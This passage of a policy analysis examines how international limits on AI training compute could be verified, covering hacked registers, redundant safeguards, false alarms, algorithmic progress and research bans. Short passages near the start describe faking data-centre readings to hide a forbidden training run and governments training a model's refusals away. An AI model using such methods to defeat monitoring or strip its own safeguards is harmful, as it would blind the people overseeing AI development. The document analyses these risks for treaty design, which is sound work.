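Verifying both limits depends on computers that hold registers of chips, training declarations, sensor readings and licences. An attacker who broke into them could change both the number of registered chips and the recorded size of a training run in one intrusion. Each system might have its own passwords and administrators, but the systems would probably share software, suppliers and staff.

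Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built together, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 while playing back recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators. Its makers had signed parts of it with keys stolen from two legitimate companies, so the same attack used both stolen keys and false sensor readings. An AI developer could use similar methods to make a data centre appear to be serving customers while it trained a forbidden model.

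AI systems could make such attacks more common because they can do some of the work that now requires scarce experts. They could also search many verification systems for the same flaw, which makes simultaneous failure more likely. Scher and Thiergart list new threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties for verification. Scher and colleagues expect that even if AI eventually helps defenders secure every important system, it will for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured. The training limits would slow the development of models that are better at attacking, but existing models would remain in use.

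Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help violate international agreements, a safeguard that doesn't depend on chips or inspectors. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. But a government that held a model's parameters could try to train the refusal away, so the safeguard would work mainly against people who use someone else's model.

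The draft complicates defence against hacking. It allows parties to use cyber operations as a last resort against a state that is developing superintelligence, but forbids them to interfere with one another's intelligence gathering. Each government would therefore have a reason to study how to break into its rivals' data centres, and that knowledge could also help it alter the monitoring equipment there.

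The technical body sends its information to both the United States and China, which makes tampering with old records easier to detect. If an attacker altered the records in one of the three places, they would no longer match the other two copies. The copies don't help if the attacker falsifies a reading before anyone receives it.

Physical evidence is harder to change from a distance. The IAEA uses more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, but it also has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and containers. A similar seal on a rack of AI chips could show an inspector that someone had opened the rack, even if every computer in the building reported no problems. It would not show what the chips were calculating.

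## What the extra layers cost in complexity

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that an extra safeguard can do harm, whereas in the beta-factor model it is useless at worst. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the plants less secure. An added safeguard can introduce a fault that disables the others. People may work less carefully when they know someone else is also checking, and anyone who feels better protected may take bigger risks.

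### Safeguards that damage each other

Sagan illustrated the shared fault with jet engines. A spare engine keeps an airliner flying when another stops, but it is also one more engine that could explode and destroy the rest. In a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, he assumed that 40% of engine failures would disable every other engine. If each engine fails with probability p on a flight, an aircraft with n engines then loses all of them with probability

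1 − (1 − 0.4p)^n + (0.6p)^n

If p were 10%, far higher than for any real engine, the aircraft would lose all power on 10% of flights with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Two engines would be safest, and four would be worse than one. According to Sagan, Boeing used such an analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

Real accidents have followed this pattern. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a United Airlines DC-10 whose tail engine exploded in 1989. The other two engines still worked, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, which backed each other up, and the crew lost their normal controls. Farnam Street describes an accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

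Under compute limits, inspectors could leak developers' secrets. They need a developer's code, data and saved parameters to re-run part of a training job, so each added check shows valuable secrets to more people. In every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, the thieves were insiders or had inside help, according to *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, Sagan's research centre at Stanford. One American and one Chinese inspector at each of 1,000 declared facilities would make 2,000 new insiders. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking a model's parameters, the parties should expect about two leaks a year.

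A leak of a model's parameters would weaken the run cap as well as harm the developer, because whoever obtained them could build on them, as people already can with open models. Scher and colleagues list leaked information among the risks of their plan. A trusted cluster would reduce the risk, if rival states could agree on how to build one.

### Checkers who rely on each other

Reviewers may be less careful when they know that others are checking the same thing. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this is partly why more than 100 reviewers missed switches that had apparently been installed upside down in NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body's staff, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would all review each large training run. Each could assume that another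 had read the code closely.

The damage depends on how quickly people become less careful as more people are added. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, compared this with models in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table applies the three rules to people reviewing a training run and gives the chance that at least one of them notices a problem.

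| Reviewers | Minus 15 points each | Times 0.85 each | Times 0.95 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found a proportional decline more plausible, because the people who run secure sites around the world employ many guards and evidently don't find them useless. He knew of no public data that would settle the question. But a second reviewer helps under all three rules, and inspectors from rival states have less reason than colleagues to rely on each other.

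Hiring is a more practical worry. Bunn cites evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that some American nuclear plants responded to the security rules introduced after 2001 with longer shifts, looser hiring standards and pressure on pay. Compute inspectors would need some of the skills of AI researchers, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict. An authority that had to find 2,000 inspectors within a few months would probably lower its standards too.

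### More protection, bigger risks

As evidence that safeguards can encourage riskier behaviour, Sagan writes that laws requiring childproof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. His main case is the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had warned that cold weather could affect the O-rings, the seals in a joint of the booster rocket. Managers dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them that the joint had a second ring, but the cold affected both. Other researchers blame pressure to launch, or a culture at NASA that had come to treat warning signs as normal.

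Governments could make a similar mistake by allowing more chips in return for an extra safeguard. Burga's proposal, for example, would have let companies import more chips if the chips came with features such as closed pods. If the limit on the pods failed, the 1,700 chips the proposal allowed could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a week, far sooner than the 200 ordinary chips they replaced.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated Sagan's three mechanisms in a security force that keeps hiring. Security rose at first and then fell, because there were soon more guards than managers could supervise and more infiltrators got in. Shirking made the fall worse. Riskier behaviour didn't reverse the gains by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure, much as Burga's larger allowance would be harmless until somebody broke the pods. The simulation used assumed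 values, so it can't show how often any of this happens.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan explains that extra guards aren't spare parts, because they can't necessarily do one another's jobs. A chip register and a run cap aren't spares for each other either, because they mostly guard different routes. Sagan's warning therefore applies best to the overlapping checks on declared chips.

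### Rules that interact

Charles Perrow's argument also covers parts that do different jobs. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Perrow, an American sociologist, concluded that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Backups can add to the problem. According to Downer, Perrow thought the Space Shuttle's many backups made its workings mysterious even to its designers. Backups also need equipment to detect a failure and switch over, and that equipment can fail.

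Combining all the layers could complicate routine repairs. Suppose a country with a million chips replaces 4,500 a year. Each time, somebody has to certify the old chip's destruction, approve the transfer of the new one, update the register, issue a firmware licence and admit the chip to its pod. If each step goes wrong 2% of the time, about 430 replacements a year run into at least one problem. A new chip with a wrong entry in the register might fail its location check, and the authority might then withhold its licence even though nobody had cheated.

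Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, for example by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. A technician who has to wait 14 days to move a chip might keep a few unregistered spares in a cupboard. Inspectors who found them would have trouble telling whether they were just spares or the start of a secret site.

Each rule also adds definitions that people can dispute. A plain chip count requires agreement only on what an AI chip is. A cluster threshold requires a test of when chips are connected, and MIRI has already had to add a memory limit to its test. A run cap requires agreement on which fine-tuning, synthetic data and failed attempts belong to one run. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, the technical body's Director-General could also change key thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days before needing the Executive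 Council's approval. A long run could therefore be legal when it starts, become illegal a week later and be legal again the next month.

### What 520 false alarms a year would do

Suppose inspectors check 1,000 declared facilities once a week, and 1% of checks on honest facilities raise an alarm. They would make 52,000 checks and face about 520 false alarms a year. The 1% rate may be optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of ordinary work, and at that rate the weekly checks would produce about 1,600 false alarms a year.

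A second layer can raise or lower that number, depending on when inspectors act. The table assumes that each layer has a 1% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real violation, and that the layers work independently except in the last row.

| When inspectors act | False alarms a year | Chance of noticing a violation |
|---|---|---|
| The only layer fires | 520 | 80% |
| Either of two layers fires | 1,035 | 96% |
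| Both layers fire | 5 | 64% |
| Both fire, and 10% of false alarms have a shared cause | 56 | 64% |

A software update that disturbed both the power readings and the chips' own records would be one such shared cause.

If one facility cheats each year, about one alarm in 650 is genuine with a single layer, and one in 1,080 if either of two layers can trigger an alarm. Inspectors who chase that many false alarms may start to ignore them. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Downer notes that the pilot disregarded vibration gauges that showed the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

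Inspectors can also take false alarms too seriously. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network nearly triggered nuclear war. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, evidence of a violation could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, military action.

If inspectors act only when both layers raise an alarm, nearly all the false alarms disappear, but a cheat can escape by defeating just one layer. The rule also doesn't work for hidden sites, because a check on declared work would never raise an alarm there, so inspectors would have to follow up a single good lead. At declared facilities, they could ask for records after one alarm and visit after two. In the example, that would mean about 20 requests a week and between 5 and 56 unnecessary visits a year.

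### Two simpler rules

Governments could avoid much of this trouble by choosing one limit and enforcing it simply. If they set a strict ceiling on hardware and did not check how it was used, inspectors would only have to count chips. They would not need code, data or a definition of a training run. American export controls come close to this in practice, and the AI Diffusion rule would have come closer.

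Scher and colleagues consider, but do not adopt, an extreme version that would scrap existing chips and dismantle the industry that makes them. A country that broke such an agreement might need a decade or more to build the hardware for a dangerous model, which would give others much longer to intervene.

A strict ceiling on hardware would prevent most ordinary use of AI. Even to enforce a training cap as high as 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling would have to be about 32,000 H100-equivalents for each party, and one cloud company in Singapore reportedly imported more than four times as many chips. A ceiling high enough to serve the public would not stop large training runs. Scher and colleagues would let chips keep running so that people can go on using existing models.

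If a run cap used only reporting, developers would declare their own runs and nobody would track chips or visit data centres. The EU's AI Act and the revoked Executive Order 14110 relied heavily on developers' own reports of run size, although neither banned large runs. Developers would reveal few of their secrets, and a university with 40 chips could keep them on its own premises.

This can work within one country, where courts, invoices and employees can expose a company that lies. Between rival governments, it leaves almost no way to check compliance. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. The weakness matters less if the cap is high, because foreign agencies would have a fair chance of noticing the hardware needed to break it. A run just above a low cap needs so few chips that those agencies could miss it.

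### The case for keeping the layers

Supporters of extra layers answer that, without complicated verification, the parties might have to switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten describe several of the verification methods as ways to avoid a complete shutdown. If inspectors can verify what chips are doing, permitted work can continue, monitoring costs less and governments become more willing to join. Scher and colleagues also expect finer control over chips to allow more safe uses with fewer inspections.

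The argument is weaker for a low run cap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as the threshold falls, because more people could break the rule. They assess only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that are much of what opponents of layering object to.

Not every layer has to be technically complex. Having inspectors count chips and set up cameras, which Scher and Thiergart say could happen immediately, requires more staff and access but adds few new interactions between machines.

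Bunn suggests a way to find out which layers are worth the added complexity. American nuclear facilities stage mock attacks to test whether their guards can defeat a specified number of attackers. These tests have exposed weaknesses even though the guards know when an attack is coming. Parties to a compute agreement could hire engineers to hide a forbidden run in a real data centre, with one layer in place and then with several, and count the detections and false alarms. Bunn wants teams independent of the guards to design such tests, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they themselves shirk.

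MIRI's plan for staged adoption leaves room for such trials. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, tracking their own chips and research, and sharing limited information. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, disclose facts about their most powerful systems and notify each other of major training runs. They would wait until after that to negotiate verifiable limits, test the inspection methods together and bring in other countries. For a while, the notices would work much like a reporting-only rule.

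Introducing the checks in stages would let the parties drop one that produced almost nothing but false alarms before anyone depended on it. But the number of chips would keep growing in the meantime, and at the recent rate of about 2.5 times a year, inspectors would have about six times as much computing power to track after two years of preparation. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably don't exist today, but warn that waiting would give governments time to build them.

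## Keeping the two limits matched as algorithms improve

Better algorithms weaken both the run cap and the cluster threshold, so fixed limits become looser every year, even if everyone obeys them.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of two strong open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a run at the cap in 2026 would match a 2025 run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still less than either model used. If it falls by a factor of six, the run would match one of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than either used.

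### How fast the numbers have to fall

To hold capability steady, the parties would have to divide both the run cap and the cluster threshold by this factor every year, because the two together determine how long a violator needs to exceed the cap. If they cut the cap to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP but left the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, the owner of 16 undeclared chips could exceed the cap in eight months instead of two years.

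The table shows how far both limits would have to fall, starting from 16 H100-equivalents and 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Threshold after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Run cap after 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 6-fold | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 10^21 |

At the threefold rate, the threshold would fall far enough within three years that the owner of a single H100 would have to declare it. At the tenfold rate, it would fall below two chips in the first year. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

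If the parties left the cap unchanged for three years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match what a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP could do at the start. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would match a run of 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the estimated size of GPT-5's training run.

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI takes its threefold figure from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and co-authors, but adds that newer data suggest a much faster trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the fall at about sixfold a year, with a range from almost nothing to 50-fold.

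Earlier researchers lacked a test that stayed useful for long, because models soon score close to full marks on most benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They then separated the effect of computation from the effect of better methods:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training computation in FLOP, k is the amount by which capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Each family used a single training recipe, so differences between its models should come mainly from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a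 given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The value for the original Llama family implies a fivefold yearly fall, compared with fourfold for Llama 2 and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. A small k means extra computation explains little of the improvement in models, so the formula attributes more of it to algorithms. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

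Tracking the models with the best algorithms for their size, instead of the most capable models, raised the estimate to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40. The higher estimate is probably the better guide for a treaty, since a violator with few chips would copy the most efficient methods available.

Even the ninefold figure could be too low for this purpose. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, but a violator could train on the output of open models already above the cap. They also assumed that progress is equally fast at every scale, although it might be faster for runs of 10^25 FLOP than for 10^21. In that case, the parties could not use one factor to adjust both the ban at 10^24 and the approval level at 10^22.

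The same model gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect if algorithms keep improving. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training computation held constant, it would still rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central estimate, a cap would reduce the recent rate of progress by less than half unless it also slowed algorithmic research.

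### Lowering the limits in time

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body test any model that developers train within the limits, to learn how capable models of a given size have become. The body would also watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform better. In an emergency, the Director-General could change thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research for 30 days.

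When the 30 days end, either the United States or China could bring back the looser limit by refusing to approve the change. At the threefold rate, the cap has to fall by about 9% a month, and the two governments would have to agree on every cut. They could instead write automatic cuts into the agreement, so that a disagreement would leave the stricter limit in place. They would first have to agree on a rate, and the published estimates leave a lot of room for disagreement.

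The draft also provides for a review conference every three years. After three years of threefold annual improvement in algorithms, the cap would be 27 times too high, and Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter.

An emergency power is better suited to a sudden discovery, but evidence of the discovery may arrive slowly. Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm, on average, in 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed. A 30-day emergency cut could therefore expire before anyone knew whether the alarm was genuine. Under a treaty, developers would release fewer new models, leaving less data for detecting a change.

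The cluster threshold is harder to lower than the run cap because owners have to move their chips. The draft allows 120 days for this when the agreement begins but sets no deadline for owners brought under the rules by a later cut. In 120 days, the appropriate threshold falls by 30% if algorithms improve threefold a year and by 45% if they improve sixfold. The authority would therefore have to cut the threshold well before it needed the lower number.

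### What an update can change

Some mechanisms need only a decision or a signed message, while others depend on how the manufacturer built the hardware.

| Mechanism | How an authority tightens it | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Run cap, approval level and list of permitted techniques | New rule | Runs it doesn't know about |
| Cluster threshold | New rule, after which owners move chips | Chips that owners keep hidden |
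| Production limit | Lower yearly quota | Chips that already exist |
| Firmware licence | Smaller allowance in the next licence | Allowances it has already issued |
| Guarantee processor | Signed update to the cap | Chips without the processor |
| Bandwidth limiter in a network card | New settings | Cables that bypass the card |
| Closed pod | New hardware | The number of chips in existing pods |

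Scher and colleagues would also let the technical body restrict chips' speed, memory bandwidth or number formats. On chips that can't enforce such settings securely, inspectors would have to make the changes and check them on site.

Closed pods are the clearest example of a limit that weakens over time. If the parties cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP threefold each year for three years, the time a pod of 128 H100s needs to reach it would drop from 91 days to just over three. With a starting cap of 10^26 FLOP, it would drop from 25 years to 11 months. To ensure a two-year wait under that higher cap after three years, designers would have to limit pods to about 60 chips from the start, and small pods can't hold the largest models.

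### When hidden sites become the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten call the FLOP threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point." They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, performs about 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. If the cap fell below that figure, a violator could break it within three months at a site that analysts might well miss. The table shows how soon a falling cap would reach that level.

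| Starting cap (FLOP) | 3-fold yearly fall | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 or 10^25 | Already below | Already below | Already below |
| 10^26 | 3 months | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| 10^27 | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

If the violator were willing to train for a year, a hidden site could match even a cap of 10^27 after about 13 months of cuts at the threefold rate. From then on, detection is the binding constraint. Further cuts still restrain developers at declared facilities but do little to restrain a government with a hidden site. Under the 10^24 cap that Scher and colleagues propose, detection is the binding constraint from the first day.

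If authorities tracked every new chip, the hidden stock would shrink as old chips wore out, but better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a violator could lose two-thirds of its chips every year and still train equally capable models. But operators of the American supercomputer mentioned earlier replaced fewer than one chip in 200 each year. The hidden stock would therefore become more dangerous for several years unless something slowed algorithmic progress.

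### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would try to slow algorithmic improvements by law. Their draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training outside monitored facilities, and into the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled or prohibited. Governments would have to monitor controlled research, let the body review it, and ban prohibited research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

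To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, follow where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly track a group that small, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics.

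Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and answer several objections to it. One objection is that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely.

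Secrecy rules also raise a legal problem. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would affect many more people and a large industry.

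The most serious difficulty is that useful research can be done with little hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue new approaches to AI unnoticed. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations he studied could have come from researchers with no more than eight H100s.

AI systems that do research would make enforcement even harder. MIRI notes that OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warns that restrictions would be difficult to verify if many people had such systems. Scher and colleagues left inference largely unrestricted because it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could contribute much to superintelligence. Models have improved since, so inspectors might also have to check whether declared inference was being used for forbidden research. A hardware ceiling would limit how many automated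 researchers a party could run, but a ceiling high enough to serve the public would still allow a great many.

Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans for future work. If a ban only halved the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly improvement factor would drop from 3 to about 1.7. The cluster threshold would then be about three chips after three years instead of 0.6, and a cap of 10^27 would stay above the three-month detection line for 4.7 years instead of 2.3.

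### Conditions for raising or ending the limits

Parties will also want to know when they can loosen the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for several things, including a research field with years of success in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project to develop AI. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed weapons and environmental treaties and found none that named specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only set out how a dissatisfied state could leave.

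Finke graded seven kinds of condition for lifting the limits by how well they track the risk, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the risk. Progress in safety research and social preparedness tracks the risk best, but governments may not accept an expert council's judgement of it. A period without AI accidents is a poor test because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and because safety under the limits doesn't show that development would be safe without them.

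Because nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose them. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke notes that developers who expected it to end could spend the final years preparing to expand. A limit on chip production that outlasted the run cap would restrict one such preparation, stockpiling chips.

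Finke imagines the parties raising the cap in steps once they meet the conditions. But a fixed cap already loosens every year as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's algorithms. The conditions therefore need to refer to what models trained at the cap can do, not only to the FLOP limit.

The two plans also treat withdrawal differently. Finke would let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. The short notice would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, so that there is time to move or disable the departing state's large clusters. Easier withdrawal might persuade more states to join, but it would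 give the others less time to react when one left.

When the parties loosen the limits, they could raise the cap and the cluster threshold in proportion and keep the two-year wait, but raising the cap first would be safer. If tests then revealed a danger, the technical body could lower the cap the same day, whereas inspectors might never find all the chips that had left declared facilities.
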